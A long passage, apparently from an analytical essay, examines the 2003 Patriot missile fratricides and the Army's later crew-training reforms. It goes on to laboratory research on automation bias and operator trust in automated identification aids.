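Better communications would have given the crew an independent check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to show them the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that with that picture they would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights, but its return procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles pointed.

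The inquiry described the operators as "fully trained". Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on recognising generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or false alarms. More of the same training would probably have made them launch sooner.

US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. It blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A Mode 4 reply would have saved the aircraft, as the British inquiry agreed. But with thousands of flights, some IFF failures were certain, and the British inquiry's eight contributory factors better explain why one failure was enough to kill two people.

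The crew trusted the software more than it deserved in that airspace and followed its wrong advice. They may not have been able to know this. As far as the inquiry recorded, nobody had told them how broad the missile criteria were, and they had a minute to decide with almost no independent information. Other people were responsible for most of the decisions that could have prevented the shot.

### The F-16, 24 March

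A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile and disabled the radar. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy surface-to-air missile system. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot had done the right thing.

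Events on the ground are less certain. Government Executive reported that the operators had left the system running automatically so they could take cover, and that the radar then mistook the aircraft for an enemy. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that they were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. Neither source cites an official finding for this.

If the reports are right, nobody was at the console to stop a launch, so the crew could not have used the veto that separates automatic mode from a fully autonomous weapon. Leaving may still have been sensible, since the soldiers were under mortar fire and their absence may have saved them from the F-16's missile. They could also have protected the aircraft by taking the launchers out of action before they left, but that would have left the troops the launchers covered without missile defence.

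Communications were a problem in the air as well. Coyle suggested that the pilot knew a missile radar was tracking him but may not have known it was a Patriot's. It is unclear from the reports whether the F-16's IFF had failed. It is also unclear how the software classified the aircraft, since a system with no role against aircraft should not have been preparing to shoot at one. But after a Patriot shot down the Tornado, any pilot tracked by one had reason to fear it. Navy Lieutenant Nathan White wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

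### The F/A-18, 2 April

White was one of two F/A-18 pilots returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over central Iraq. Patriot batteries near the city of Karbala were protecting the Army's advance on Baghdad. Their crews had a strong reason to expect missiles, because intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads.

By then some units had changed how they operated because, according to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look at each target after the Tornado was lost. They kept the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby so they could not fire. This separated the firing mode from the launchers' status, two settings an operator might easily confuse.

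| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | No missile can leave | A missile leaves only if an operator authorises it |
| **Automatic mode** | No missile can leave | A missile leaves unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers were on standby, the battery fired no missiles in either mode, so nothing in its behaviour would remind anyone which mode it was in. The difference appeared only when someone made a launcher ready, and commanders would normally do that because a threatening track was already on the screen.

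The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the events of 2 April, based on Central Command's summary. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion command post, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery nearer the front, which Riggs identifies as Echo Battery, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on its own position.

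The tactical director then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says he meant only to prepare for a possible engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the crew would still have had to authorise the shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system was already tracking an object it had classified as one. Readying the launchers removed the last barrier to firing. The first available launcher fired, two missiles were launched, and White was killed.

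Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. If he did not know how the settings interacted, teaching him would have helped. If he knew but forgot, he needed a conspicuous display of the mode or a rule that crews switch to semi-automatic before readying a launcher. Hawley's account also leaves open that the director may have understood both modes but been wrong about which one the batteries, miles away, were using.

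In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve an attack on a particular track. With some launchers on standby, the tactical director gave an order only about their condition. Whatever he knew, that order sounded like a step before the decision to fire. A partial switch-off of this kind can therefore be more dangerous than semi-automatic operation, because people believe they have restored human control when they have only postponed automatic fire.

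Hawley had earlier written in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that standby was not a good way to prevent automatic engagements. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

#### Did someone approve the shot?

Some accounts do not attribute the launch to a misunderstanding about modes. The Washington Post says the command post ordered it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. In that account, Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved without independently examining the information, which would make the failure ordinary automation bias.

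Central Command's summary fits Hawley's version better. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes it as saying that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles were launched. According to the summary, soldiers also violated the procedures for obtaining that status. Ten months earlier, Riggs's unnamed sources had given a similar account, in which an officer ordered the launchers up and this began a sequence that led to an automated launch.

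Still, the two explanations overlap. The people in the chain believed the missile was real, and nobody had looked closely at the track. Had the system been in semi-automatic mode, they might well have authorised the shot themselves, so it is impossible to say that White would have lived. The confusion over modes did not create the false missile track, but it removed one more chance to check it.

According to Riggs's sources, an operator could press a tab to see the target's flight data, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone did so. White radioed that he could see them launch, and they destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later, according to his father's account, reported by NBC News. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement.

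#### A missile that was never there

According to Central Command's summary, the batteries mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says instead that the missile track was entirely false and came from electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. They flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, searched for it and found the F/A-18.

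Postol suggested a possible source of the interference in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Batteries stood so close together that one might have picked up another's radar signals, and the computer might have matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft nearby. Postol had no access to the battery's data, and according to Riggs the battalion's data recorders were not working that night, so Postol's explanation is plausible but unproven.

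If the track was false, better IFF on White's aircraft might not have saved him, because the crew thought they were looking at a ballistic missile, which nobody expects to reply to an IFF query. Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles did not protect him either. That restriction is only as reliable as the software's ability to tell missiles from everything else, and here the classification failed.

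Central Command found that each battery's report made the operators and the command post more confident that they had detected the same real missile. But the batteries used the same kind of radar and software in the same airspace, so the second report added less evidence than an independent one would have. If Postol was right, the second battery may even have helped produce the false track that it seemed to confirm.

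The display in Echo Battery's control station then showed that the missile had been destroyed, and the crew celebrated. Hawley doubts that they knew for certain they had hit an aircraft. A crew that learned only from its console would have recorded this engagement as a success and trusted Patriot more the next time.

#### Two batteries that held fire

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen showed the second F/A-18, flown by White's fellow pilot, first as an unknown track and then as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that officers there received orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and did not fire. They had more time than Echo Battery because they were further from the front.

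The next day Echo Battery's own radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to fire alone. Its officers did not believe the display and did nothing. The sources thought the tracks were friendly aircraft.

These accounts are second-hand, but they are the best evidence that Patriot crews could reject the system's advice. Alpha Battery's crew checked the advice before rejecting it. Echo Battery's crew was also right to hold fire, as far as anyone knows, but did so partly because it had lost confidence after a terrible mistake. If one of the 15 tracks had been a real missile, the crew would have disbelieved that track too and let the missile through.

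### How often Patriot was wrong

In *Armed Forces Journal*, Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the main phase of the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft. In *Patriot Wars* he describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, although the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile. The same events can make Patriot look dangerous or almost flawless, depending on the denominator.

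| Measure | Count | Rate | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements that destroyed a friendly aircraft | 2 of 11 | 18% | Armed Forces Journal |
| Coalition flights that ended in a Patriot shootdown | 2 of about 41,000 | 0.005% | Flights from the Defense Science Board |
| Missiles threatening defended areas that Patriot engaged | 9 of 9 | 100% | Defense Science Board |

The first rate is the relevant one for deciding how much scrutiny a shot needs, because it measures what happened once Patriot fired. It is very imprecise, with only 11 engagements, but nobody would accept anything close to it as normal in air defence. The second rate measures the risk to a pilot on an average mission. It is a poor measure of the software's quality, since many of those flights may never have passed near a battery or looked anything like a missile.

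Both rates can be true because there were so many friendly aircraft. Over 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 flights, a ratio the Defense Science Board rounded to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. Up to 60 batteries could each observe many of those flights, so there were millions of opportunities to misclassify one.

Crews would also have seen many more errors than the two that killed people. Riggs puts the number of false missile tracks in the hundreds. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a think tank, who found 23 Iraqi missile launches in the Army's report. If there were 200 false tracks and each real missile appeared once, only about one missile track in ten was real. The true share might have been higher, because several batteries could track the same missile, but a missile symbol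 alone was clearly weak evidence of a real missile.

Samson used the 23 launches to dispute the Army's claim of a perfect record. The nine reported intercepts make up 39% of those launches, but that percentage is not a fair measure of Patriot's performance either, because the Army did not assign Patriot to protect every place where a missile might land. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as definite successes and the ninth as a probable one, and reported that none of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. It called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success" but also found serious fault with how the system treated aircraft.

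### Trained to trust, then forbidden to fire

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's software, displays and procedures did not suit the war. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would make sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only a few missiles, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

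Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews that the board's report confirmed the system had performed as designed. Hawley similarly says the crews did what their training and their commanders had encouraged them to do. Both statements can be true. The problem was that the designers had built the system to defend against mass attacks, the Army had taught its soldiers to use it that way, and neither had prepared them for a sky in which nearly everything was friendly.

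Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. He does not conclude that people should approve every shot. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrived together, operators who insisted on checking each one could be overwhelmed, and he counts that as the opposite error of trusting automation too little. The Defense Science Board likewise asked for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. The Army began its training reforms after the war.

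During the war, the Air Force responded more quickly and crudely. After the F/A-18 was lost, it withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required a battery to get its specific permission for each engagement. This removed most of the danger to friendly pilots, and it was an understandable decision after two shootdowns in ten days, with no agreed explanation for the second. Joseph Cirincione, who had led the congressional study of Patriot's performance in 1991, thought the Army should have stood the system down after the first shootdown.

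The decision meant that Patriot could no longer reliably do its main job of shooting down ballistic missiles, which often arrive before a battery can ask permission to fire and get an answer. Hawley thinks it in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries launched no more missiles in that phase of the war and, luckily, faced no more Iraqi ballistic missiles.

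## Retraining Patriot crews after 2003

Withdrawing Patriot's authority to fire protected friendly pilots but left the crews no better at telling a real missile from a false one. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air defence artillery, emailed John Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory. Hawley recalled in 2017 that Vane wanted to know how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

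Vane also thought that crews understood too little of what their displays showed. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes him as worried about "absolute trust in automation". Five years later, in *Armed Forces Journal*, Hawley gave the phrase as "unwarranted trust in automation". The milder wording fits the evidence better, since at least two batteries had reportedly refused to believe their screens during the war.

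### What the laboratory found

Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry files, interviewing people around Fort Bliss (then the home of Army air defence) and watching Patriot crews train. Hawley reported in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that soldiers practised air battles much as they practised packing up and moving the battery, by memorising a routine and repeating it. A crew could become fast and confident this way without ever having to decide whether the software had labelled a track correctly.

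The Army's own board of inquiry also criticised these "rote drills", and thought Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". That standard was Table VIII, the eighth of twelve stages in crew training and the entry-level certificate. Air defenders told Hawley's team that it was a learner's permit. It showed that a crew could carry out the procedures in an ordinary battle, where things were what they appeared to be.

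The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the most important positions in the battery's control station and the battalion command post, and its personnel system reassigned them before they had mastered the job. Operator training left out what prewar tests had revealed about misclassified tracks.

Hawley wrote or co-wrote most of the public accounts of this work, but the board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training. Hawley criticised his own field too. He reviewed 20 years of assessments by the Army programme meant to fit equipment to its users, and found no discussion of whether Patriot's operators could supervise the system effectively. When tests revealed human errors, officials often dismissed them as training problems to fix later, and then mostly didn't fix them.

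### Why watching takes more expertise

Patriot's developers assumed that automation would reduce the need for training. But they still relied on people to notice the computer's mistakes, even though engineers had automated the engagement because they expected the computer to do it better than people.

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, use psychologist Gary Klein's model of expert decisions to explain the problem. Under time pressure, experts recognise a familiar pattern, recall what worked before, and imagine how that action would play out now. They rarely list and score their options. An experienced operator might notice that a supposed missile is moving at the speed of an aircraft, while a novice sees only a missile symbol.

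Drills teach operators to work the equipment and follow procedures, which is enough as long as the software is right. If the software makes a mistake, the operator has to solve a problem that no procedure covers, and needs to understand how the software reached its answer. Operators who have only been watching the system also take longer to notice something abnormal and to take over. Hawley interprets Vane's "one minute of panic" as this kind of delay.

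The US Navy reached similar conclusions after more than ten years of research prompted by the Vincennes shootdown. It found that marginally skilled operators could not form an adequate picture of the battle, however good their displays were. It also found that ships had to train whole teams, and train them to adapt as well as to follow procedures.

### The proposed training

Hawley and Mares wanted crews to learn the routine job first. Soldiers would learn the equipment, then form crews and fight simulated battles with few ambiguities. Once a crew could do this reliably, trainers would introduce unfamiliar situations, unreliable automation and surprises.

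Having crews replay the two shootdowns of 2003 would not be enough, because the next failure might look different. Also, after about three uses with the same group, trainees recognise a scenario and start trying to beat it instead of learning from it.

A crew facing a doubtful track needs to know how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification. Crew members also need to share what they know and catch each other's mistakes. Hawley and Mares suggested borrowing from the teamwork courses that airlines give flight crews. In one study of Army aviators, this kind of training worked about as well as keeping the same people together, which would be useful in Patriot units with constant turnover.

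Trainers would judge crews on how they handled whole battles of known difficulty as well as on individual tasks. Instructors with recent experience of the job would immediately explain what had gone wrong and why, then let the crew try again.

The 5th Battalion of the 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment already had a training programme that Hawley and Mares considered an excellent base. It set these deadlines:

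| Stage | Deadline after joining the unit | Simulated battle the soldier must handle |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, Tables I–IV | 90 days | Low intensity, difficulty level 5 |
| Intermediate, Tables V–VIII | 180 days | Medium intensity, difficulty level 11 |
| Advanced, Tables IX–XII | 270 days | High intensity, difficulty level 16 |

More intense battles are not necessarily more ambiguous. If every label in a crowded attack is correct, fighting it off gives a crew no practice at doubting labels.

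Hawley and Mares also thought 270 days was too short. They cite a rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex job. At that pace, 270 days provides about 1,850 hours, although earlier schooling also counts towards the 5,000. Israel took at least 31 months to certify the officer who controls a Patriot battery's fire, and American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months.

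These comparisons show that other organisations thought the extra time worthwhile, but not how many errors it prevented. The 5,000-hour figure also does not come from research on Patriot. The case for keeping soldiers in the job longer is still strong, because when a soldier leaves soon after certification, the unit loses most of what it taught them.

### An exercise with a false missile

Hawley and Mares set out a general method for building a scenario. Applied to the F/A-18 shootdown of 2 April 2003, it would produce an exercise along these lines:

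1. The trainers choose the skill they want to teach, which is deciding whether a track marked as a ballistic missile is real before anyone readies a launcher.
2. They break it into smaller skills that the crew can practise separately. These include checking the firing mode and launcher status, opening the track's flight data, and asking the battalion what other sensors show.
3. The crew fights a battle in which the labels are correct. It includes a real missile that the crew must engage in time.
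4. In the next battle, a missile symbol appears to be heading for the battery, and a neighbouring Patriot battery reports it too. The flight data show the speed of an aircraft. Nobody has warned the crew that anything unusual will happen.
5. An instructor records whether an operator opened the flight data before someone readied a launcher, whether the officer giving the orders knew the firing mode, and how long the decision took.
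6. The instructor goes through the decision with the crew immediately. The crew then fights another battle with a different fault and some real missiles.

The exercise includes a neighbouring battery's report to test whether the crew mistakes it for independent confirmation. It also includes real missiles so that the crew doesn't learn that holding fire is always safe. Hawley and Mares wanted operators to avoid both blind faith in the system and "wholesale mistrust".

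The crew in an exercise like this knows that something will happen in the next hour or so. The exercise therefore trains them for the minute of panic but does little to show whether they would be alert after a long, uneventful shift.

### The software test of 2005 and 2006

The Army soon had an opportunity to train crews differently. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, a Patriot unit trained for an operational test of Post-Deployment Build 6, a software upgrade intended to fix many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. Hawley's team observed the preparations and evaluated the human side of the test. The unit followed the Army's usual process for introducing new equipment and then did its own crew training, so this was not a controlled trial of the training that Hawley's team had proposed.

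The Army also used the test to try a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team in the battalion command post, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, this team would take over the firing decision from the two operators in each battery's van. The team had to show that it had a better picture of the battle and could still decide quickly enough to stop a ballistic missile.

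The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. According to Hawley, trainers concentrated on getting through the events and paid too little attention to what the soldiers could do afterwards. They neglected air battles, the unit's main task in the test, and their standards, methods and feedback were inadequate. He does not list the missed objectives or give pass rates, so it is hard to tell how far the crews fell short.

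During the test, crews shot down friendly aircraft far too often, in conditions similar to those of 2003. The system lost or mismatched tracks, and units lost their network connections. Hawley also saw a lot of "re-scripting", in which test planners restrict events to what the crews can manage. This makes a test easier to complete but less informative, because a real enemy won't limit its actions to suit the crews.

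The poor preparation also made the results hard to interpret. When a badly trained crew using new software fires at a friendly aircraft, evaluators can't easily tell whether the crew, the software or both were at fault. For the same reason, the test could not show how many of the errors better training would have prevented.

The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. Even so, the official request to release the software mostly ignored the human errors and training problems, partly for bureaucratic reasons. When equipment failed a test, its programme manager had to submit a repair plan, and the evaluators monitored progress. For training failures, the evaluators could only inform the commands responsible, which did not have to respond.

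### A trial of expert-led training

Hawley's team then worked with the Air Defense School on a demonstration of the training they wanted. Staff at an advanced Patriot training facility had complained that many crews arrived needing extensive remedial lessons. The demonstration aimed to address this problem with separate simulators, new lessons and expert soldiers as instructors. Its main feature was deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on what they find difficult and get immediate feedback from an expert.

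The title of Hawley (2007), *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery*, indicates that the trial took place in an operational unit. In *Armed Forces Journal*, Hawley reported that the training performed well and was well received, but he gave no figures. A favourable assessment from a course's designers is weak evidence that the course would prevent a wrong shot in combat.

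The Army then let units acquire the extra simulators but did little to adopt deliberate practice, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. Hawley cites decades of military research suggesting that the design of the training often matters more than the realism of the equipment, so the simulators may have been less useful than the practice the Army mostly left out.

### What had changed by 2017

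By 2017 the Army had made several of the changes that Hawley wanted. Hawley thought the most important was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had also increased oversight of firing decisions and introduced the Weapon Safe control. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to query the system about a track.

But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, either at the school or in units, and had added most of the new material to the old courses. Operators still left the job before they became truly proficient. Hawley thought the Army had only partly corrected its reliance on rote drills. In tests of later software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when something happened that they hadn't trained for.

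Other officials saw some of the same problems. By early 2011, J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, had concluded from the latest Patriot test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army Evaluation Center had said almost the same about the earlier upgrade.

In a 2017 report for the Army Research Institute, *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings wrote that most air defenders' training still favoured technical knowledge of their system over decision-making and problem-solving. They drew partly on Hawley's work, so their report does not support his view entirely independently, but they also interviewed Patriot experts and trainers.

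Graves and colleagues built a desktop course around a fictional air defence mission in the south-eastern United States. It used unclassified information and did not reproduce the Patriot console. Soldiers at Fort Bragg rated their own skills before and after the course. Their ratings rose in all 11 areas, but only six of the gains were statistically significant.

This is encouraging, because a course without classified simulators is easier to distribute. But soldiers who feel more skilled may not be better at spotting a false missile. Hawley had similarly criticized the questionnaires the Army used in Patriot tests, because operators new to a system often don't know what they are missing.

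### Is an untrained crew any check on the system?

Hawley concluded from his 35 years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Officials could claim to have kept "positive human control", he wrote, when all they had was "a warm body" at the console. In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues had defined a person as having positive control only if that person decides whether to fire through conscious problem-solving, rather than by uncritically accepting the machine's recommendation.

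How literally true the claim is depends on the firing mode. In automatic mode, the software controls every shot if the crew never intervenes. In semi-automatic mode, the system is effectively automated only if the crew approves everything it recommends. If the crew freezes, the system won't fire, which could be just as dangerous but is a different failure.

A useful test would measure what share of the software's wrong shots a crew stops, and what share of its right ones. With no crew, both figures are zero. A good crew stops most of the wrong shots and almost none of the right ones. A crew that stopped 30% of each would affect the outcome, but it would do no better than stopping shots at random.

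Hawley's claim does not apply to every poorly trained crew. Alpha Battery's officers belonged to the force he criticised, yet they reportedly checked a false missile track and held fire, though they had more time than Echo Battery's crew. His claim is better read as a warning that a right to veto is of little use unless the crew can recognise when to use it.

The Army could measure this by running the same scenarios with the software alone, with ordinary crews and with expert crews. Hawley does not report such a comparison from the 2006 test. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues found little published information about how people actually supervise automated air defence.

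In the same 2017 paper, Hawley doubted whether anyone could be "adequately trained" to supervise such a system. He wrote that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably, because they are so bad at staying vigilant and keeping track of the whole situation. Taken to its limit, this argument would undermine his case for better training, since even the best crew could not reliably check the system.

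Separating the task of noticing a problem from the task of judging it makes the two views easier to reconcile. Training probably does little to keep operators alert through an uneventful night, but it can help them interpret a suspicious track once they are looking at it. Weapon Safe helps with noticing, because the operator has to respond before the system fires. Whether that response is more than a reflex depends on the operator's expertise.

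### Too little trust under a mass attack

Requiring consent for every shot is also dangerous. If checking a track takes ten seconds and 20 ballistic missiles arrive within a minute, a crew that checks them one at a time will get through six. If the crew must consent to each engagement, the other 14 will not be engaged. Hawley accepted that an attack like this clearly requires near-autonomous operation.

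He therefore set three conditions for using such systems prudently. Users have to accept that the system can fail, and build trust through experience of particular situations. They also need expertise, which they develop by working through difficult cases. And developers have to be able to revise a design as they learn how people use it. The Army usually ran its most thorough tests when development was nearly complete and there was rarely time or money to rethink anything.

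The first two conditions apply to under-reliance as much as to over-reliance. A crew that has practised only with false missiles may learn to check everything, so its training should also include mass attacks in which the right decision is to let Patriot fire.

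## Laboratory experiments on automated identification aids, 1990s to 2010s

The 2006 Patriot software test combined poor training with new software, so evaluators couldn't tell which had caused the wrong shots. In a laboratory, psychologists can give two groups the same task and aid and change only one thing, such as what they tell each group about the aid's accuracy. Most participants in these experiments were students watching gauges or looking at photographs, so the results are better for explaining why people rely too much or too little on an aid than for predicting how often soldiers will.

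### What an aid adds and what it costs

Skitka's flight task, in which students obeyed about four in six wrong directives, also had a control group that worked without an aid. In all, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing the right button. The aid announced all but six of the events and told the student what to do, but six of its directives were wrong.

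| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid had come to wait for it to announce events. Boredom can't explain the difference, because both groups sat through the same flights.

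They still did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and losing about six where it failed. But that total gives every mistake the same weight, and an air force would not accept losing six friendly aircraft in exchange for 11 extra interceptions.

The aided students resisted about 35% of the aid's wrong directives and made errors on only about 6% of the events it had handled correctly. On average, they guessed that about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated the aid but still obeyed it too often, so a questionnaire about trust would have led a trainer to address their low trust instead of their over-reliance.

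Professional crews made similar errors in a NASA study of cockpit checklists, which Hay summarises in his Modern War Institute article. Some crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper ones. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked to each other less before deciding. Such discussion is supposed to help a crew catch one member's mistake.

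Skitka then tested whether a second person reduces errors. In a group of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so a partner with nothing else to do might have caught more errors. The result is still discouraging for a Patriot control station, where two operators watch the same classifications and often have other things to do.

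### Why people ignore some aids and stop watching others

An aid can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing something, and people adjust differently to each. Psychologists call acting on an alert "compliance" and use "reliance" in a narrow sense to mean taking no precautions while the aid is silent. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens used this distinction to explain how people work with imperfect aids. False alarms make people slow to act on the next alert, while misses make them stop relying on silence, so they keep watching the raw data and have less attention for other tasks.

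Suppose two radar aids each make ten errors a week. One raises ten false alarms, and its operators learn to finish what they are doing before they look at an alert. The other misses ten aircraft, and its operators keep scanning the screen but respond at once when it sounds. Only the first crew is likely to respond late when its aid detects a real missile.

The two habits are less separate than the example suggests. In an experiment that Dixon and Wickens published with Jason McCarley in 2007, misses mainly reduced reliance on silence, but false alarms damaged both habits and hurt overall performance more. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), still described the independence of the two as a matter of debate. False alarms probably do more damage partly because they interrupt people, who soon discover that they are false, while people may never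 find out about a miss.

Whichever version is right, the theory predicts that crews are most likely to ignore warnings of rare and deadly attacks, even when the sensor is excellent, because the base-rate problem that Parasuraman and Riley raised in *Humans and Automation* is worst for the rarest threats. It also predicts that crews are more likely to leave an aid switched on and unchecked if it seldom raises a false alarm.

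Echo Battery's behaviour in 2003 fits this prediction. After many false missile tracks, and a disastrous one, its officers disbelieved 15 more.

### Pointing, recommending and acting

Aids also differ in how much of the decision they take over. In the early 1990s, Adelman, Cohen and colleagues compared several displays for an expert system (software that applies rules taken from human specialists) in an air defence task modelled on Patriot. They reported the results in *Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance*. One display directed operators' attention to the cases that needed it most. This worked for those cases, but operators did worse on less critical cases that still mattered. They handled these better with a display that let them choose where to look.

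Even when the aid is right about priorities, a crew whose screen keeps bringing up the most threatening track will have less time for an airliner whose identity is slowly becoming ambiguous. Adelman and colleagues also let some operators create rules for the system, which improved performance with every type of display.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two experiments that compared giving people information with telling them what to do. Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots whose simulated aircraft was icing up. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was accurate, but did worse than with no aid when it was inaccurate, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that the advice was wrong. The aid that recommended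 a response did more harm. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar result in command-and-control decisions, where wrong advice did the most harm when the aid named a single best option.

Manzey and colleagues did not find the same pattern, so these results may not be a general reason to give operators only information. In their experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also listed the repairs, and a third carried out the whole repair once the student approved. Students were about equally prone to over-rely on all three, but those who had used the third had more trouble when they had to return to manual control.

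An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used a similar simulation, bears on Patriot's firing modes. People spent more time cross-checking when the aid acted unless they vetoed it than when it only recommended actions. Most critics of automatic fire would expect the opposite. Perhaps people look harder when they know the aid will act without their approval. However, the veto had a fixed time limit, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, and Manzey and colleagues thought that this and strong practice effects made the result hard to interpret. At most, the experiment gives reason to doubt that having to press a button to fire will make a crew think harder.

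### Finding a soldier, and telling friend from enemy

The task closest to an infantry soldier's was looking for camouflaged soldiers. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, comparing how much people relied on an automated aid and on another person in a visual detection task. Dzindolet and others published three further studies in 2003, in which students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

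The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, which leads to under-reliance. The researchers then told some students why the aid might err. This explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

An explanation of why an aid makes mistakes can therefore correct under-reliance but cause over-reliance. Its effect probably depends on whether it helps the operator judge each case. If students learn that an aid mistakes dark bushes for people, they can check for a dark bush where it reports a soldier. If they learn only that software has difficulty detecting camouflage, they have a reason to excuse its mistakes but no way to spot the next one.

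Past reviews that pooled many experiments estimated that aids less than about 70% accurate interfered with performance more than they helped. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cautioned against applying that figure to target identification, because it is an average over very different tasks. A single percentage also does not show whether the errors are misses or false alarms, or whether the operator has any way to check the aid.

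#### A rifle that asks who is there

Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands studied a rifle-mounted combat identification device. It sends a query to whoever the rifle is pointing at, as IFF does with aircraft. It reports "friend" if a transponder on the person's helmet replies and "unknown" if nothing does.

How a soldier should respond to "unknown" depends on the ratio of enemies to friends in view. Suppose a soldier can see 50 enemies and 50 friends, and a quarter of the friends have broken transponders. The device will report about 62 unknowns, of whom 80% are enemies. If there are instead 20 enemies and 80 friends, the device will report 40 unknowns at the same failure rate, and only half of them will be enemies.

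The soldier can also see the target, and has to combine the two kinds of evidence. If both possible mistakes are equally bad, the soldier should fire when

(odds of an enemy, given "unknown") × (how strongly the target's appearance favours an enemy) > 1.

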